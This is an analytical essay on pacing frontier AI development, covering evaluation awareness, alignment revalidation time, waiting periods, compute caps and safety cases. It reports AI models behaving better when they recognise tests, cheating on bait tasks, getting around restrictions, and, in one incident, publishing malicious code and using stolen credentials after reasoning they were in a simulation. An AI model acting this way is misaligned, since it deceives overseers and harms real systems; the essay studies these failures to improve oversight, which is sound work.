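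A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also looks at the model's internal activity. One tool for this is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One part of the autoencoder turns the numbers representing the model's internal state at some point in a text into a written description, and the other part tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the internal state. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, though in the researchers' tests the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

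In Anthropic's alignment audits, an AI investigator with tools of this kind reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts link the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more in four recent models. It was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

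cheema's complaint is that these figures don't show whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's findings about Mythos 5.1 include examples of both. In one audit, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It declined to make major decisions for the user and kept suggesting friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the readouts described the conversation as a graded exercise. In other transcripts, the readouts suggested that the model thought its environment was fake and that the testers had given it an opening to do something unauthorised, and it did it. The first model might be less careful with a real user, and the second might be more careful in a real system.

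Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds bad behaviour in 10, and the model's awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 430 (43%). If the 10 are outside the 430, and the model would have misbehaved in all 430 had it believed the situations were real, the true rate of bad behaviour is 44%. If the 10 are among the 430, and the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was at stake, the true rate is zero. Both extremes are implausible, but the 43% figure can't be used to narrow the range.

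It is also hard to say how fast awareness is growing, because the available figures count different things. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* reports that in about 29% of test sessions, Mythos Preview internally represented that it was in a test without saying so. This figure, from April, includes sessions where the unspoken suspicion had no effect, while the 43% figure from November requires a link to a choice. Mythos Preview would probably have scored below 29% on the stricter criterion, in which case the real rise was steeper than the one from 29% to 43%. But the 29% leaves out sessions where the model voiced its suspicion, and including those would have raised it.

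Counting how often models mention that they might be in a test isn't a good substitute. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Mythos Preview did this about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, but mainly because it refused more requests and worded its refusals differently.

To find out how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness and see whether the behaviour changes. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Mythos Preview, the model cooperated with misuse more often and became more deceptive. These effects were small but consistent, so the ordinary audit had made the model look a little better than it was.

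Fable 5.2, a newer model, showed a much larger effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of peralice's other bait tasks but did cheat on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws. A developer that tested it only with obvious bait would therefore have overestimated its honesty.

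*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, and all six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured, correctly or not, changed its score a lot. This may fit peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

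A developer can't correct for this by marking down every good result by a fixed amount. Running the same test more often doesn't help if the model recognises it every time. Extra time is useful if the developer spends it comparing test results with real use, as OpenAI has started to do, but much of a new model's real use comes only after people have begun to rely on it.

Anthropic completed its pre-release checks of Mythos 5 but missed serious misalignment. It released the model on 9 June 2026 with a full system card. It later discovered that in one of its own hacking tests, the model had published malicious software that real systems installed, and had used stolen credentials to get into a company's database. Anthropic wrote that "our pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

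The model had kept reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran it from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A mistaken or convenient belief that a situation is a test can therefore lead a model to do real damage. This is a different problem from a model behaving well because it has recognized a test.

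### Whether anyone can find a repair

Amodei thinks that extra time would be very valuable now. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers would have learned little from models that couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He calls today's models a "gold mine of insight". He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had another year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical capabilities.

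Westover (2026) is more pessimistic about what checks can achieve, arguing that nobody currently knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The argument appears in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop.

Both could be right, because Amodei is talking about reducing the risk and Westover about showing that it is low. Researchers could make models much safer over two years and still be unable to show that any particular model poses little risk. But if Westover is right, no amount of testing with present methods can give a developer high confidence that a dangerously capable model is safe. The ratio of revalidation time to available time then has no finite value, and a developer given six months instead of three still couldn't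 finish. Westover still wants to slow AI down, partly to allow time to develop a science of risk assessment, which might eventually make such a check possible.

The aftermath of the Mythos 5 incident gives each side some support. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the source of the biased reasoning but couldn't identify a single root cause. Later models still did better. In a simulated version of the hacking test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate. So a developer can partly repair a fault without knowing its source, which gives Amodei's view some support.

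But 30% is still a lot, and the improvement is uncertain. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. Similarly, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better in AISI's test because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. A developer can't confirm a repair with a test that the repaired model recognises, and if test awareness explains much of the difference, the repair is smaller than the results suggest.

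According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a proper search for causes would include running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, investigators would also remove parts of the training data and retrain at least part of a model to see what changes. This work is slow, which is a good reason to give checks more time. But more time doesn't guarantee that investigators will find a cause, or that a repair based on it will also work in a stronger model.

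On this evidence, Amodei is probably right that another year or two would be worth having. Partial repairs lower the risk, and for models with limited capabilities they may lower it enough. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, a developer would need much stronger evidence than a fall from 80% to 30% in a simulation, and nobody can say how long getting that evidence would take.

### Acting on the result

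In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "very low". In April, after Mythos Preview, it kept the rating but described the risk as higher than for previous models. It raised the rating to "low" on 14 August because the incident disclosures had made it less certain, but according to the Mythos 5.1 system card, it believed that its earlier arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation".

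Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a worse rating than its own arguments required. The revision also shows how provisional the result of a finished check is. Mythos 5 had been available for more than two months when Anthropic revised the rating. The earliest of the four incidents, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January, before Anthropic issued its "very low" rating in February. The company already had the transcript when it made that judgement, but it hadn't found the incident and didn't look for such cases until OpenAI's disclosure in July.

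Anthropic tightened its monitoring and added tests for the behaviour it had missed. It released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 18 days after the risk report. A "low" rating doesn't oblige the company to hold back a model, so the release was consistent with that rating. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what a developer would do if a check's results required it to keep its best model out of use for six months.

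Competition would make that harder. Westover expects companies to face strong pressure to continue, and thinks it will do the most damage where the evidence is confusing, because people can then find a reason to approve the model. Writing about Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz says Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides on "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks this mostly leads to good decisions, but he wants the company to say what score would have triggered its next biology threshold. Amodei presents coordination between companies as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage, which implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some of it.

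People also fail to act for reasons other than competition. AISI, which sells no models, had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

The size of the jump matters even if there is plenty of time, because a check after a large jump is harder to protect from being cut short than an equally long check after a small one. If a new model would make a company's researchers 5% more productive, the company loses little by isolating it for six months. If the model would double their output, the company gives up a lot with every month of waiting, and the staff will have many urgent reasons to start using it.

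### Slow growth can fail too

The word "only" also implies that growth is safe if it is slow enough for every check to finish. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous result before slowing down to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Driving slowly reduces this risk, but a slow car can still go over if the driver doesn't know where the edge is.

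Suppose a developer takes three years over each doubling of capability and fully checks every model, but all its tests miss the same fault. Each model passes, which makes the developer more confident in the tests. The fault may first show up in a model strong enough to do serious damage because of it. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about Anthropic's biology tests. The results improve modestly with each model, and he isn't convinced that the method would catch a decisive change in advance.

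Some failures don't require a stronger model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. Someone can also steal a model that has passed every check, then retrain it or run it without safeguards. Westover points out that a thief might take a company's research methods before the company has built anything dangerous. And a developer can run more copies of a model it has already approved. About 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face incident, and testing a single agent couldn't have shown how they would organise themselves.

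Going slowly can be dangerous if others move quickly. Westover lists, as a smaller concern, the risk that a long pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first.

Speed still matters, partly because slower progress leaves more time to learn from survivable accidents. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the incident's investigators calls it a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, halving the pace of progress would give developers 12 to 24 months to understand what went wrong and to find and test a repair, though they might still fail.

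### The version of the claim that survives

One defense of the original claim makes it almost true by definition, but of no use to a developer. It counts revalidation as complete only when the evidence justifies the stated level of confidence, so if a model fooled its testers, they never finished. The developer can't tell when this has happened, because the results look the same as those of a successful check.

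If a developer doesn't have enough time to revalidate alignment after a capability jump, it lacks good grounds for relying on the new model, though the model may turn out to be fine. Enough time gives the developer a chance to get those grounds, but only if it runs its tests under containment and monitoring, knows from earlier models how well the tests predict real use, confirms each repair on new tests, and is willing to keep the model out of use when the results are bad.

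The size of a jump matters separately from its speed, because a larger jump makes revalidation harder. The model can do more damage during testing and is more likely to recognize that it is being tested. Repairs that worked on its predecessor may not work on it, and the company loses more by waiting. A long hold after a huge jump is much better than no hold, but it doesn't make the jump as safe as a series of small ones with the same total time for checks.

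## What the comparison implies for how often stronger models are built and used

At METR's main estimate of Anthropic's recent progress, 2.4 AECI points a month, a three-month check whose results cover six points gives a ratio of 1.2, so the results arrive too late. To lower the ratio to 0.5, where one team can work without leaving gaps, a developer could space out its steps so that growth fell to one point a month, or keep building at the same rate and shorten the check to about five and a half weeks.

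A developer could also take smaller steps. That leaves the ratio unchanged if the average pace stays the same, but it keeps any single step from exceeding the range the evidence covers. Anthropic could in principle have split the eight-point step to Claude Mythos Preview into two four-point steps by stopping at an intermediate snapshot and measuring it.

Another option is to keep an unchecked model from working on its successor. This changes today's ratio only a little, but it limits how much each model can speed up the development of the next. It also prevents a misaligned model that no one has checked from influencing its successor.

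Some steps in an alignment check have to happen in sequence, and no rule can make them faster. Most of the proposals made in 2026 therefore try to control when developers build or use stronger models.

### From an open letter to a set of rules

In late July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, count more than 1,300 signatories from every US frontier company and report that OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support the same day. The letter did not specify what pace would be slow enough.

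In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause. A pause halts progress and later resumes it, while pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it as security and institutions improve or fall behind. Leicht complains that nobody has defined how pacing would work, so supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

Amodei's September essay was still fairly general. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators came first because nobody could verify the rest without them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

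Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a US law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. The law would also require the embedded evaluators and set a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks developers can build it safely.

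### Waiting periods

The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on later models. Amodei calls this an experiment and may extend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to commercial pressure.

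Others want much longer waits. Westover suggests, as a stopgap, that companies use only models at least six months old for AI research, or only models made by the end of January 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had earlier proposed a delay of about nine months. One reason is the risk of sabotage, since a delay that long postpones the point at which a model doing AI research is capable enough to align the next model to itself instead of to its developers.

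None of these proposals bases its number on a measurement of how long a check takes. Amodei gives a range and leaves the rest to an agency, Westover offers six months as one example of a possible rule, and Lifland and colleagues call nine months a best guess. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) comes closest to deriving its number, with a delay that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. Those are still round numbers, but it gives the right kind of reason for the increase, which is that stronger models have problems that take longer to surface, for example in long tasks, in models with memory, and in large groups of agents.

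The intervals Anthropic and METR have published give a rough idea of what would fit into each wait. The third column shows how far Anthropic's best model would advance during that wait at the recent pace METR measured. The company's research tools would be behind the frontier by the same amount.

| Wait | Proposed or adopted by | AECI points | What would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic | 1.1 | A 24-hour review and a large automated audit, but no six-week repair |
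| 60 days | Amodei, lower figure | 4.8 | One repair and reassessment as long as that of Mythos Preview |
| 90 days | Amodei, upper figure | 7.2 | Two such repairs, but not METR's 97-day review of misalignment |
| 6 months | Westover | 14.5 | METR's 113-day review, then one repair |
| 9 months | Lifland and colleagues | 22 | Two 113-day reviews in a row |

Fourteen days is therefore enough time to find an obvious fault, but probably not to fix a difficult one. It is still better than the one day allowed for Mythos Preview before Anthropic's staff began using it widely. Sixty days looks defensible for a developer that relies on its own judgement. If an independent organisation has to agree with that judgement, even 90 days would have been about a week too short in the autumn of 2026.

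A fixed wait also needs a rule about when the clock starts. Suppose testers find a serious fault on day 20 of a 60-day wait and the developer finishes retraining on day 55. If the clock keeps running, the repaired version can be deployed five days later with almost no testing. If the clock restarts, the developer loses eight weeks by making the repair, which gives it a reason to call the fault tolerable. annawang's version starts a separate clock for each snapshot when the developer files a fingerprint of its weights with an auditor. This prevents last-minute swaps but delays repaired models. A shorter second wait for small repairs might be a sensible compromise, though someone would have to decide which repairs count as small.

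The rule's scope matters as much as its length. Anthropic's wait applies only to research aimed at improving future models, so it would allow staff to use an unchecked model for other work. Early versions of Mythos Preview got around restrictions during ordinary internal use, and a ban on research into successors would not have prevented all of that. annawang would forbid all internal use except for safety testing or in emergencies. This would be a greater burden on the company, but it better fits the reason for waiting.

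A company could also break the rule without anyone noticing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that nearly any limit on AI research fails if the company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. Even a waiting period that sets no limit on computing power therefore depends on an auditor knowing what the company runs on its computers.

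### The pretraining delay

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Straits Times, no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to the dozens who moved earlier. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

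This delay gives testers longer with the existing models before a stronger one exists. Unlike a waiting period, it doesn't guarantee them any time with the stronger model once Anthropic has trained it. The extra staff could be worth more than the six weeks, since they will presumably still be working on safety after January.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. They can both be right because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the next model starts later but benefits from better methods. The company gives up some of its lead over competitors without delaying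 later milestones much.

### Permission by safety case

A fixed wait ends on a set date even if the check hasn't finished. Under safety-case permission, a developer must make a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use, and outside reviewers must accept that argument before the developer may use the model that way. This approach fits revalidation most closely because the wait lasts as long as the check. A trivial update might need a week, and a model like Mythos Preview might need several months.

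Amodei's framework leans this way, since it would let the government block both commercial releases and internal training or use when a model poses an unacceptable risk, with a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. In August, Lifland and colleagues described a limit on risk, enforced by independent assessors, as their best guess at the ideal system. They gave the example of a ceiling of 1% existential risk a month for each company. Even that is far from strict, because a company at the ceiling for twelve months would pose a cumulative risk of about 11%. The ceiling is also far more precise than published risk ratings such as Anthropic's "low".

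Westover's main objection is that nobody can yet make a convincing case for a dangerously capable model. He adds that vague standards would let regulators favour one company over another. Companies would also have a reason to avoid hacking tests and other tasks in which a model might do something alarming, since they could lose permission because of the results. If they ran fewer such tests, the public would know less about what the models can do.

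According to Westover, competitors will also find it hard to believe a company's promise to stop once a model looks dangerous. Slowing down now is more credible because the company has already given something up. If the danger appears, governments may have only weeks to negotiate an agreement that takes years.

These are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone, but weaker reasons to leave them out, and Westover wants risk assessments to inform the pace. A law could require both a safety case and a fixed minimum wait, so that a company under pressure couldn't shorten the check to a day. A bad result would extend the wait. Amodei's proposal already includes most of this, since it would let an agency lengthen the waiting period and block a model's use.

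Liability could push in the same direction. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Under such a law, a company that waited the required 60 days while its testers were asking for 90 could still have to pay for the harm that followed.

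### Limits on research compute

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the inputs to capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping this research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027. In their illustrative example of a company today, capabilities research gets 64%, customers get 19%, and research that doesn't improve capabilities gets 4%. The company would move the freed computing power to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI) by a year.

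A back-of-the-envelope calculation gives a sense of how strong the cap is. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If a company cuts the research share from 64% to 15% and its labour stays the same, progress falls to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52% of its former pace. The ratio of revalidation time to available time would fall from 1.2 to about 0.6. The real slowdown would probably be greater, because AIs doing research run on the same computers, so the cut would also reduce the company's labour.

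Tadepalli also argues that computing power explains more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR estimates. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more experiments to run, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. If he is right, limiting compute would slow progress more than restricting the use of the newest models.

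The main objection is that companies could cheat or argue about definitions. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job, sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, and publish the totals for an auditor to verify. They admit that the two kinds of work are hard to separate. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to evade it. Two of their biggest worries are that companies could use undisclosed computers or label capabilities research as something else. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

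The August proposal by Lifland and colleagues deals with the definition differently, by requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish, with few exceptions. That leaves at most 5% for secret capabilities work. A company could still mislabel its research as safety, but it would generally have to publish that research, so competitors could read it.

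An economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) raises a different doubt. In the model, a company can take extra computing power for safety from either its customers or capabilities research. Moving computing power from customers to safety early on lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe under full-speed development to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. In both cases, the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

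This suggests that the AI Futures proposal might misallocate computing power, because much of it would go to customers. But Gan's result depends on how readily computing power turns into safety knowledge. Alignment checks also need calendar time, which adding computers doesn't provide but cutting capabilities research does.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting on LessWrong as elifland and romeo, 2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would like both, because a cap slows research at once while a waiting period has more effect later. In the table of waits, a 60-day-old model is about five points behind the newest at today's pace, but it would be almost fifteen points behind if growth became three times as fast, so a company would then lose much more by waiting.

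### What the modelled delays measure

Lifland projects how much waiting periods would delay two milestones. The first is full automation of AI research, when an AI is as good at it as the best humans. The second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks.

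These projections assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. They are also medians of wide distributions. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The agreement between these results and the projections suggests the arithmetic is right, but it adds little independent support because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model.

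That model is sensitive to its assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted it to treat one research skill separately, the ability to tell whether an improvement on a test will matter in real use. The white-collar milestone arrives in February 2029 if AI gains this skill slowly, and in June 2027 if AI gains it as fast as other research skills. That 20-month gap is several times the delay a 60-day wait would cause. The effect of a wait may be less uncertain than the milestone's date, but 126 days is not a precise forecast.

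Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for, because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one held back. This is a strong criticism of waiting periods as a way to postpone superintelligence, but it is much less relevant to whether a waiting period gives testers time to finish a check.

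The earlier example, in which each doubling of capability takes half as long as the last, shows the difference. Each doubling needs the same amount of work, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the company is allowed to use it. The table compares three cases: no rule, a two-month wait before each model can help with research, and a cap that halves the pace of research.

| Months to build | No rule | Two-month wait | Half the research pace |
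|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Model 2 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Model 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Total | 22.5 | 25.5 | 45 |
| Guaranteed time before a new model helps with research | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When model 1 is ready, the company has to work with its old tools for two more months. In that time it does a sixth of the work on model 2, when it could have done a third using model 1. The wait therefore delays model 2 by only one month. The waits before using models 2 and 3 each add another month, so model 4 is ready three months later than it would have been without any waits.

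The wait adds only three months over two years, and it gives testers two months with each of the first three models before that model can influence its successor. That is enough if a full check takes two months. The wait also lengthens the fourth step from six weeks to ten, so the check on model 3 now ends before model 4 exists. The company falls behind again at the fifth step. Model 5 takes six weeks, so it arrives before the check on model 4 has finished, though no unchecked model helped build it.

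Halving the pace delays model 4 by almost two years and leaves enough time between all four models for a two-month check, but the company can still start using each model the day it finishes training. Someone who thinks alignment needs years of new science should care most about the total delay. The guaranteed wait matters more for a developer that has a working check but keeps running out of time to complete it.

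### Rivals and the law

The usual objection to slowing down is that others won't. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* cites Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need agreement among several well-resourced companies in several countries.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage over China is computing power, about nine to one, rather than a few months' lead in research. A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On that estimate, the US company could slow to about 53% of full speed and still keep pace.

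The 15% cap would slow research to about 52% by the earlier calculation. Both figures are rough, but together they suggest that the cap would use up nearly the whole advantage in research speed. The existing lead would remain, and US companies would still have far more computing power for running their models. The margin would shrink if export controls on chips failed, a case Parrack considers.

Chinese companies might slow down too. Lifland and colleagues argue that these companies learn from American models and could steal American methods, so slower US progress gives them less to copy. Parrack adds that a lead means little if a rival can steal a model's weights overnight, and that slower development gives companies time to improve their security. Pacing may also slow development less than people expect, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed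 OpenAI by weeks to months.

All this makes a wait of two or three months seem feasible. It doesn't settle the case for a slowdown of many years, which Lifland thinks is necessary to make the risk very small. He agrees that the US lead is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

Antitrust law is a narrower obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they offer, which might include a joint promise to delay better models. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids the problem because the company adopted it alone. A law imposing the same wait on every company would also avoid it, since the companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves. The problem mainly arises before such a law exists,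 when each company may be willing to wait only if the others do.

### A larger jump afterwards

A pause in training can also create the kind of jump it was meant to prevent. If a company stops training new models but continues its research and keeps buying chips, it builds up an overhang of capability that it could realise quickly once training resumes. At METR's recent pace, six months of research without a new model would add about 14 AECI points to that overhang. If the company realised all of it in one model, the jump would be more than twice the hypothetical six-point range of validity.

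Anthropic's pretraining delay could have this effect on a small scale. Six weeks of progress is a little over three points, and the next model might gain most of those on top of the step Anthropic had planned. The company could deal with this by testing intermediate snapshots and stopping if one exceeded the range.

Waiting periods avoid much of the problem if they restrict the use of a model but not its training. annawang chose this design partly for that reason, and partly because a rule against training the next snapshot would encourage developers to save fewer snapshots for testing. Stronger models still accumulate, but testers can examine them. The overhang then consists of models the company has built but not yet used, which are much easier to measure than methods it hasn't tried.

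A compute cap also creates an overhang, because going from 15% back to 64% in one day would give researchers more than four times as much computing power. A regulator could raise the cap in stages and require a check after each one, so that no stage brought more progress than the evidence covered.

### The cost of waiting

Slower progress also delays any benefits from AI. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause could become permanent. Heavy investment drives much of the current progress, and if investors lost confidence, the money might not come back for a long time. This objection is stronger against an open-ended halt than against a 60-day wait, during which a company could keep selling its existing models.

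In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long to delay launching superintelligence to give people who are already alive the most expected years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most deaths from disease and ageing, but it might also kill everyone.

In the simplest version, p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and s is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. Ordinary mortality is m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch, which gives people another 40 years on average. After a successful launch it falls to m₁ = 1/1,400. The best delay is

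t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If safety work removes a fraction f of the remaining risk each year, then s = −ln(1 − f). The formula gives these delays for two starting risks:

| Risk removed each year | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
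| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The delay is longest when safety progress is moderately slow, because very fast progress soon finishes the work, while very slow progress barely lowers the risk as people keep dying. At the best time to launch, the remaining risk is (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s), regardless of the initial risk. That is about 19% if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, and about 3% if it removes half. Faster safety progress therefore justifies waiting for a much safer system, even though the wait is usually shorter.

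Many people would find a launch at 19% monstrous. The result depends on counting only people alive now, most of whom will otherwise die within decades. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now living would wait far longer. Bostrom leaves that view for later work and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The dependence on s is useful even to someone who rejects those values. A delay is worth more when testers and researchers can use it to lower the risk, so it matters that Anthropic is reassigning staff as well as moving dates. *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom)* discusses whether the model could recommend the same delay again every year. Under the formula, it does so only if the risk hasn't fallen. If the risk starts at 50% and halves each year, the best delay is 3.9 years at first and 2.9 a year later. If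 a regulator keeps renewing a waiting period and the risk estimate never changes, either the safety work isn't succeeding or nobody can measure its success.

Bostrom's more detailed version supports waiting after training rather than before it. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the system to study, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year. He therefore often favours moving quickly towards human-level AI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. The repair of Mythos Preview fits this view, since Anthropic found the worst faults only after it had the model. But moving quickly at first would make the jumps in capability larger and give developers less practice with weaker systems. Bostrom is also considering a single launch, while a developer that uses each model to build the next has to make a similar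 decision every few months.

Another version adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 10% risk would pass five independent tests 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk would pass all five 33% of the time. Such tests can expose a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still improve the outcome, because the best policy is to launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. A fixed 60-day period doesn't allow this unless someone has the authority to extend it when the tests go badly.
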